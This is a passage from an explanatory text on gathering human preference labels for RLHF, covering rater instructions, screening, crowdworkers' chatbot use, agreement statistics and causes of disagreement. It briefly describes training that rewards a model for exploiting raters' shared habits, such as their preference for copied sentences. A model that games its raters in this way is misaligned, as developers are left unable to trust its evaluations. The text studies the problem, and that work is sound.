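Ziegler's raters received a few lines of instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had labeled. The instructions listed good and bad qualities of a summary but didn't explain what to do when they conflicted. They also didn't mention copying, which turned out to be a serious omission.

Such conflicts are common because most answers have some fault. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of two summaries of a post by someone anxious about planning a wedding. One said the writer had doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, which wasn't quite what the post said. The other accurately reported the writer's fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law, but left out most of the story. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

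Instructions can settle many of these cases in advance. Stiennon's team listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and asked raters to give more weight to those near the top of the list. They also supplied worked examples and a glossary of Reddit slang.

For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues wrote a more detailed rule. Raters were normally to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could prefer a less truthful or harmless answer only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly worse in those respects, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

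Yet the same team had told raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, so the reward model learned different priorities from those used in the final evaluation. The team also revised its instructions several times. Revisions are often necessary, but a developer who doesn't record which version each label was made under may later mistake a change in the instructions for a change in the model.

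According to *RLHF Deciphered*, poor instructions can make labels systematically biased as well as noisy. Ziegler and colleagues suggested replacing some comparisons with a less ambiguous task, such as describing or correcting a problem in a summary. Two raters who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

### Filtering a crowd or training a team

Ziegler's team left quality control largely to its supplier, Scale AI. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted raters and had them label many items. Items that several of them agreed on became benchmarks with known answers, which Scale mixed into the freelancers' ordinary work. Its software estimated each freelancer's accuracy and adjusted how often benchmarks appeared, and Scale dropped the freelancers who did badly.

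The system had to return labels quickly so that training could continue. By the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The benchmarks also became easier to recognize as training changed the policy, because they contained answers from the original model and looked less and less like the other items. Trusted raters had to agree on every benchmark, so the set probably contained few of the close cases where good judgement matters most.

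Ziegler and colleagues blamed this setup for their failure to catch the raters who rewarded copying. Filtering also added costs, because the project had to pay for benchmark answers and discard work by people who failed. In a short training run, this overhead could easily exceed the cost of the labels the researchers used.

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. During paid training, recruits all judged the same set of comparisons, and for some of these the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

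In the main task, raters saw the summaries before the original post. They wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation", and only then read the post and made their choice. Raters who read the post first might not have noticed that a summary was vague, because they would already have known the story. One Reddit user's summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which might suggest that a long relationship had just ended, or that a couple had waited three years to go out. The post was about the writer's first date ever, with someone the writer had met a few days before.

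Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a pool shared with other raters. The researchers used these questions to measure how often raters agreed and to show raters where they had disagreed. They also compared their own choices with each rater's and held office hours.

To check whether the raters' standards were drifting, the team had them compare summaries from one supervised model with summaries by Reddit users in most batches. Neither source changed during the project, so a large shift in the raters' preference would have meant that the raters had changed. The preference stayed roughly constant.

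This approach brought the raters' choices much closer to the researchers' own, but the team changed the question format, the timing and the training of raters all at once, so we don't know which change was responsible. Removing labels from raters who had agreed with the researchers less often did not improve the reward model, which suggests that training raters is more useful than filtering their labels afterward.

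### Screening and working conditions

InstructGPT's prompts covered a much wider range of subjects, some of them sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on more than their rankings. Candidates also had to flag text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic or political content. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements on both the rankings and the flags. Candidates then wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for a score of roughly 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The team asked this because it wanted raters from varied backgrounds but could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers made the final selection subjectively.

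It is unclear how much the screening helped. The team also hired people from the same suppliers without testing them, and these raters agreed with one another at least as often as the screened ones did. The test may still have helped the team find people who were better at spotting harmful text, its main purpose, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for consistent rankings.

Even well-chosen raters produce poor labels under bad conditions. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but doesn't prevent boredom. In a voluntary survey, InstructGPT's raters generally said they enjoyed the work and were paid fairly, though some found the tasks repetitive.

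Raters' standards can also change over time. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad had people score the same term twice, the two scores differed more often when more time had passed between them. Initial training is therefore unlikely to be enough for a project that lasts months, and raters need regular feedback or examples to remind them of the standard.

### When raters use chatbots

These quality checks were designed to catch raters who misunderstood the task, rushed or clicked at random. Raters can now also give the work to a chatbot. If the developer doesn't notice, they will treat an unknown model's feedback as human preferences.

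In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace, to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognize machine-written text that 33–46% had used a language model. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers, and estimated that about a third of workers there had used one.

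The Prolific study also tested countermeasures on 720 workers. Without them, an estimated 28% or so used language models. The rate fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked people not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image, which workers couldn't copy as text. Asking people to use their own words had almost no effect. Of the 31 workers whose responses contained strong evidence of chatbot use, such as text from the ChatGPT interface, only 11 admitted it.

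The countermeasures had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request and apparently wrote their own summaries included fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking copy and paste also removes a useful sign of chatbot use.

More recent results differ greatly between marketplaces. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. Neither pay nor approval ratings explain the gap, since the pay was identical and every participant had an approval rating above 98% from previous work. Requiring a high approval rating evidently does little to keep out raters who use a language model.

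On Prolific, Xu and Malkin detected no chatbot use in a group they had asked to avoid AI. On Mechanical Turk, they tried disabling copy and paste, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29% gave useless responses, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The keystroke record was missing in 14% of cases, which suggests that some participants had switched off the code that blocked copying and pasting.

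Xu and Malkin's most useful sign of chatbot use was a participant copying at least ten words from the survey and pasting in at least ten from somewhere else. Unusual speed was a poor guide. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many researchers still look for speed. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written responses from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use, 28 named fast completion as a sign. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey itself.

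All these figures come from tasks that required writing, so they don't measure how many raters use chatbots to make comparisons. Chatbot use is harder to detect in comparisons, because a rater only has to click and pastes nothing back. The only trace may be that the rater copied the answers out, and a rater who takes a screenshot avoids leaving that too. Ordinary attention checks don't help much, because chatbots pass them easily. Checking agreement with other raters may not help either, because in the data that Bansal and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 agreed with the consensus of three people almost as often as a fourth person did.

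*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes safeguards for a task closer to comparison, in which people chose labels for posts about well-being. The researchers prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents (AI programs that operate a web browser) and flagged anyone who selected and copied text. They put three attention checks in every set of 30 posts and excluded a participant's labels for a set if the participant failed two of its checks. They acknowledge that no procedure can rule out AI use completely.

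Developers can also ask raters to explain some of their choices, as in *HEART*. This gives developers text to inspect, but it also gives raters another reason to use a chatbot. Open questions unrelated to the task can also help detect chatbot use. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist or technologist, compared with 1 of the other 153. A question like this will probably stop working as models change or participants learn its purpose.

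### A checklist for setting up the task

1. Take prompts from real use where possible. Remove duplicates and personal information, and reserve some users' prompts entirely for testing.
2. Label a sample within the team first. If the researchers can't agree on what makes an answer good, the raters won't either.
3. Show complete answers in random order, and include some from the latest version of the model.
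4. Use pairs with a strength scale for short prompts. For long ones, ask for a ranking of about four answers, and keep all the pairs from a prompt together when dividing data between training and testing.
5. State which quality should win when two conflict, and give examples of close cases. Store the version of the instructions with each label.
6. Pay by the hour, including for training, and test recruits on items like those they will actually judge.
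7. Have several raters answer 10–20% of the items, and discuss the disagreements with them. Replace hidden test items whenever the model changes.
8. Repeat one fixed comparison between two unchanging sources in every batch to detect drift.
9. Tell raters which uses of AI are allowed. With their consent, record copying and pasting before deciding whether to block it.
10. Check each batch before training on it.

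## Measuring how far raters agree

A developer can measure how reliable labels are by having several raters judge the same items. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, raters choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post agreed 72% of the time. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, raters picking the best of four summaries agreed only 46% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the number of options, because two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two options but only a quarter of the time when there are four.

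### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It is (0.72 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.44, for Stiennon's raters and (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.28, for Ziegler's. Stiennon's raters were still more consistent, but the gap in kappa (0.16) is smaller than the gap in raw agreement (0.26).

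Both calculations assume that raters choose every option equally often. This is reasonable when answers appear in random order, but not when one label is much rarer than the other. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked Prolific workers to compare two messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf. The workers also marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant. They agreed on 78.4% of the labels for leaks and 75.8% of those for omissions. But they marked omissions in only 16.5% of messages, and two people who each marked 16.5% of messages at random would agree 72% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²). Kappa was therefore only 0.12 for omissions, compared with 0.56 for leaks.

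A low kappa doesn't always mean raters were guessing. In one check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, one person accepted all 200 pairs of situations and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. With only one rejection between them, we can't tell whether they would agree on which pairs to reject.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

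alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For simple choices, alpha and kappa are usually close. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can treat scores of 1 and 5 as further apart than scores of 1 and 2. For pairs of raters, weighted kappa can also account for the distance between scores. The common quadratic version squares that distance, so opposite strong preferences count as far more disagreement than opposite slight ones. Oddly, two raters who slightly prefer opposite answers count as no further apart than two who prefer the same answer, one slightly and one strongly, although only the first two disagree about which answer is better. A weighted kappa of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean the same amount of agreement as an ordinary kappa of 0.4.

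### Published agreement rates

Raters choosing between two answers generally agree 60% to 80% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) reports that crowdworkers agreed with the researchers on roughly 63% of about 320 comparisons. The researchers selected workers by how well they wrote instead of how they judged, and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

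One of the higher agreement rates comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that these raters agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without. Leaving out ties removes many of the closest comparisons, so it raises agreement even after correcting for chance.

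The kappas below are calculated as if raters chose every option equally often, except the one in the last row, which Tamber and colleagues calculated from their data.

| Study | What people chose | Who is compared | Answers shown | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Most cheerful continuation | Two raters | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | | Rater and researcher | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
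| | | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best summary | Two raters | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| | | Rater and researcher | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better summary | Two raters | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| | | Rater and researcher | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Better answer | Two screened raters | 2, from rankings | 72.6% | 0.45 |
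| | | Two unscreened raters | 2, from rankings | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | More helpful or more harmful answer | Rater and researcher | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Better answer | Two raters | 2, or a tie | 63% | 0.45 |
| | | Two raters, ties left out | 2 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Tamber and colleagues | Better message | Two raters | 2 | 78.1% | 0.61 |

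Ziegler's figures in the table come from the paper's appendix. The main text puts agreement between researchers and raters at 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries, but the appendix gives those figures for agreement between two raters, so the main text probably reports the wrong row. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the main text's figures in their survey.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Stiennon's raters seem to have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the margins of error for those two rates are two and four percentage points, respectively. A developer who measures 72% agreement on 200 shared comparisons has a margin of error of about six points, and would need nearly 900 comparisons to reduce it to three.

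The difficulty of the pairs affects agreement at least as much as the choice of raters. In Stiennon's project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, but their choices were then no longer independent. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if most of their AI judges agreed that one message was better, which probably removed many close cases and helps explain their high figure.

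Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. An overall preference requires weighing helpfulness against safety, and two raters who agree on both qualities can weigh them differently.

Agreement on ratings of individual answers varies even more. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had Prolific workers rate how well chatbots support people's control over their own decisions, and found an alpha of 0.32 between each worker and the average of the others. *IndoPref* (2025) reports 0.965 between two groups of native speakers who rated the relevance of answers in Indonesian, a much narrower question than whether an answer respects a user's agency.

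Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When their original preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between two raters would remain if one person did both ratings.

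### How filtering inflates agreement

Some of the highest published figures describe only the labels that a developer kept. NVIDIA has released several preference datasets with labels from raters at Scale AI and, later, a second supplier. *HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for its earliest helpfulness scores. The team then clarified its guidelines, removed untrustworthy raters and kept only the three closest of up to five scores for each sample, which raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which scores still differed widely raised it to 0.791. By then, the team and its supplier had discarded about half of all the labels.

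Clearer guidelines may have made the raters more consistent, but the rest of the improvement came from selection. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), shows the effect of selection more clearly. Its raters compared the same answers on a scale of preference strength. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs whose labels varied widely, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average label showed no preference. Selection accounts for this whole increase, because the raters did nothing differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), reports 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs after similar selection.

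Keeping only the closest labels can make random choices look like agreement. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between A and B without reading either, at least three must choose the same answer, so the closest three labels will agree on every item.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual labels in two datasets to measure agreement. Weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using differences between its helpfulness scores as preferences, and 0.268 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. MultiPref allows ties, which make up about 26% of its labels according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Raw figures like these are a better benchmark for a new project's first labels than 0.89, which is out of reach without similar filtering.

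### What 72% agreement implies about one rater

An agreement rate doesn't directly show how often a rater is right. To estimate that, suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each rater independently finds it with the same probability *p*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.72

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.83. Each rater is right more often than the two agree, because they disagree whenever only one of them is wrong.

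Now take the majority choice of three raters. It is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.92

A researcher who is as fallible as the raters will agree with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%.

Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons to run a very similar check. One rater's choice matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters matched it 77% of the time, close to the model's 78%.

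The model's assumptions are still too simple. Some comparisons have no right answer, raters differ in skill, and *p* depends on the difficulty of the pair. At the opposite extreme, 44% of the comparisons would be so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other 56% would be pure toss-ups. Raters would again agree 72% of the time (0.44 + 0.56 / 2). But taking a majority wouldn't help, because the majority of three coin tosses is no easier to predict than one toss, so the match with a researcher would stay at 72%. The observed 77% suggests that much of the disagreement in Stiennon's project consisted of errors that average out. Figures like these have margins of a few points, so the exact mixture can't be worked out from them.

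The difference between the two cases matters when a developer estimates how good a reward model could be. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. That would be correct if all the disagreements were toss-ups. If the disagreements came from independent errors, a model that always found the right answer would match one expert about 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92%. Bai and colleagues found some evidence that a model can exceed the agreement between people. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

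### One label each or several

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could buy one label for each of 3,000 comparisons or three for each of 1,000. Under the independent-error model, the first dataset would contain about 500 wrong labels. The second would contain about 75 wrong majority labels, but it would cover a third as many comparisons.

Information theory gives a rough way to compare labeling 3,000 items once with labeling 1,000 items three times. A label that is right 83% of the time carries about 0.35 bits of information about the right answer, and a majority label that is right 92% of the time carries about 0.61. The totals are around 1,040 bits for the 3,000 single labels and 610 for the 1,000 majorities, so single labels provide more information for the same number of ratings. The third rating is often redundant because the first two raters agree on 72% of the items, which already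 settles the majority. This calculation treats new prompts and answers as free and every comparison as equally useful for training.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. They gained nothing by filtering out weaker raters and low-confidence choices, because even those labels carry information. A rater who is right only 75% of the time still provides about 0.19 bits per label, more than half as much as one who is right 83% of the time. Discarding labels that have already been paid for saves no money, so it is more useful to identify weak raters early and spend the money on better ones.

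For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's researchers asked three people to score every answer and added two more when the first three disagreed strongly, for an average of 3.41 raters per answer. A reward model trained on these scores got 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The same base model got 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. But HelpSteer2 also had stronger answers, different prompts and a new pool of about 1,000 raters, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra labels helped. Adding raters only where the first ones disagree is still a sensible way to limit the number of labels. Tamber and colleagues also did this when their raters had no clear majority.

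Pooling non-expert judgements predates RLHF. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, gave five language-labeling tasks to workers on Mechanical Turk. On the task of rating emotions in news headlines, the average of about four workers' ratings matched the quality of one expert's. Headlines are much easier to judge than long chatbot answers, and on harder material even pooled judgements can differ. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, had graduates grade how well documents answered search queries in their subject. One panel's average grades had a rank correlation of 0.773 with those of a second, independent panel, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents identically.

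Collecting several labels per item is most valuable in a test set, where a wrong label penalizes a model that answered correctly. It is also the only way to learn which items people disagree on. To find such items, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected choices from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts. A majority label hides this disagreement, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) questions what such a label measures when several answers are acceptable.

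How much agreement a developer needs also depends on how the labels will be used. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two pools of raters disagreed widely on individual items but ranked the models in the same order. Errors on single items can cancel out when the labels are used to rank models, but a reward model trains on the individual items.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

In the independent-error model, the "right answer" is the one the raters tend to choose. Raters who share a mistaken standard can therefore agree as often as raters who share a correct one.

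Suppose that in a fifth of the comparisons, something about the worse answer, such as a confident tone, leads each rater to choose it 83% of the time, while in the rest each rater chooses the better answer 83% of the time. Two raters will still agree 72% of the time, because they are equally consistent on both kinds of comparison. But a single label will be right only 70% of the time and a majority of three 75%. Even a thousand raters per comparison couldn't get above 80%. A researcher who isn't misled would agree with a rater about 63% of the time, so detecting the problem requires checking the raters' choices against those of someone outside the pool.

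Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The researchers agreed with these workers 63% of the time. The disagreements could come from shared mistakes like this one, ordinary carelessness or both, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish them.

Ziegler's figures are more informative because they include agreement within each group. If raters and researchers had the same standard and differed only in how often they guessed at random, the kappa between the groups would be the square root of the product of the kappas within them. This would give 47% agreement between raters and researchers on cheerful continuations, close to the actual 44%. For summaries it would give 52%, but the actual figure was 38%, lower than the 46% between two raters. The margin of error is about five points, so chance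 is unlikely to explain the gap. The raters seem to have applied a standard of their own to summaries, which fits their known preference for copied sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it. A good result shows that the model learned what those raters reward, and training rewards the model for exploiting their habits. To find mistakes the raters share, a developer can have someone check a sample of the preferred answers more thoroughly than the raters had time to, comparing each summary with its source and opening every link.

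## Telling rater error from real difference of opinion

An agreement rate measures how often raters disagree, but not why. In one example from the data that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. If two raters choose different answers, one may have clicked without reading. They may have imagined different situations, since the prompt doesn't mention who the gift is for. One may think a helpful answer should be thorough, and the other that it should be brief. They may have different tastes or, on a more serious subject, different values. Or one may have no settled preference and would have chosen the other answer an hour later.

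Disagreement caused by rater error needs a different remedy from disagreement caused by a real difference of opinion. Keeping a random click as a minority view only adds noise to the data, while retraining a rater who prefers short answers removes an opinion that many users may share.

| Cause | Typical sign | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater misses obvious faults and changes choices on repeated items | Better conditions, retraining or a new rater |
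| Ambiguous prompt | Each choice fits a sensible reading of the request | A clearer prompt, or a model that asks what the user meant |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Each rater is consistent but gives different reasons | A clearer definition, or separate questions about each quality |
| Different values or tastes | Choices stay the same after the developer clarifies the question | Keeping the disagreement in the data and deciding whose view applies |
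| No settled preference | An attentive rater's choice changes with time or wording | A "no preference" option, and less weight on the label |

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the individual labels of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were contested. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

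The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, several of which could apply to the same pair. Three of the researchers then tested the list on 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
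| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. Their list has no category for mistakes by the rater, and its last row covers mistakes by the chatbot. Reading two answers shows how they differ, but not which difference a rater noticed. If someone had clicked at random on the necklace question, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length.

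Ordinary errors can produce many contested pairs when several people judge each one, so the number of contested pairs also doesn't show whether raters really differ in opinion. The independent-error model assumes no differences of opinion. If each rater is right 83% of the time, four raters would all make the same choice on only 48% of pairs (0.83⁴ + 0.17⁴), and at least one would dissent on the other 52%. This figure isn't directly comparable with MultiPref's 39%, because MultiPref allows ties and the researchers left out slight disagreements.

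### Answers without opinions

Some raters may have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point about RLHF in *Position*, drawing on survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many apparently had no view but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

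Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is a response from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. They recommend excluding it or giving it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the wording.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a misread answer or a misunderstood scale, so the developer should fix the task or screen the raters.
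- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if they aren't fully settled. This is the kind to train on.

One proposal is to test raters' consistency in four ways: asking the same question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and checking whether the rater takes a coherent position across related items. None of these would expose a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring". Detecting this misreading requires interviews or statistical comparisons of how different groups respond to the same items.

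The team looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. For PRISM, 1,500 people talked with chatbots and scored the answers on a slider from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield et al., *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). For PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

PRISM's researchers found 136 cases in which someone scored near-duplicates at least 15 points apart. The answers were identical in only 65 of these, and in 44 of those 65 they also came from the same model. These 44 cases are the clearest evidence of inconsistency, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West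 is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they show that large inconsistencies occur but not how common they are. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about greetings and thanks, so, as expected, they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. PRISM's participants also scored answers in groups of two to four, so the same greeting might have looked better or worse depending on the other answers in its group.

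The team also reports that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar prompts they rated. This figure is hard to interpret because the answers differed in more than half of the 136 cases, and different answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores.

In PluriHarms, the researchers picked out three pairs of differently worded prompts that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and a score of 0 to a similar request phrased in terms of maximizing power output. A non-expert might reasonably have missed that the two requests were equally dangerous.

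Averaging across raters removed the inconsistency for one pair of prompts but not for another. On two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor prompts, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding raters would help with the inconsistency on the security questions, but on the reactor prompts it would only give a more precise estimate of the effect of the wording.

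The paper examines what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. To measure consistency, the team compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The half of raters whose scores varied less within themes gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The team then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking their majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

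There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who distinguishes mild cases from severe ones may look less consistent than one who scores them all near 100. This could explain part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings. Second, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, but using only the less consistent half also flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two, because it matches either 17 of about 91 prompts or 28 of about 150. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts a random half would have flipped. The result shows that the choice of raters can decide close cases, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this filtering improves a reward model.

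In the same study, age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency, so these characteristics would give a developer little help in screening out inconsistent raters in advance.

### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

Both analyses used scores on a 100-point scale, but most RLHF data consists of comparisons. Scores can drift even when a person's preferences don't. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

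The best available check is the small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. When raters had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 59% for slight preferences. The gap is in the expected direction but could be due to chance with so few comparisons. Some of the 12 strong preferences that did not repeat may have changed to "about the same" rather than reversed.

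Other evidence suggests that raters disagree more often about whether a difference between two answers matters than about which answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had already dropped a sixth person for agreeing less with the others, which raises measured agreement.

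Group preferences can be stable even when individual choices aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split their judgements into random halves. The preferences in the two halves matched closely (reliability of about 0.97). That is reassuring for a developer choosing between a few kinds of answer, but less so for one training a reward model, which learns from individual pairs.

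Ghafouri and colleagues' warning therefore applies most strongly to harm ratings, contested subjects and close comparisons. It applies much less to pairs where only one answer follows the instruction. Such pairs make up much of the useful data early in training.

### Whose judgement the model learns

Even a consistent preference reflects the particular people who hold it. InstructGPT's developers acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of their contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They noted their own influence too, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Most of the customers who supplied prompts came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. The developers didn't claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. Because most comparisons had only one label,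 they couldn't see where their raters disagreed.

Kirk and colleagues created PRISM to study how much the choice of raters matters. Its participants were born in 75 countries and included samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person described their values in a survey and then held about six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. In each conversation, up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. Participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

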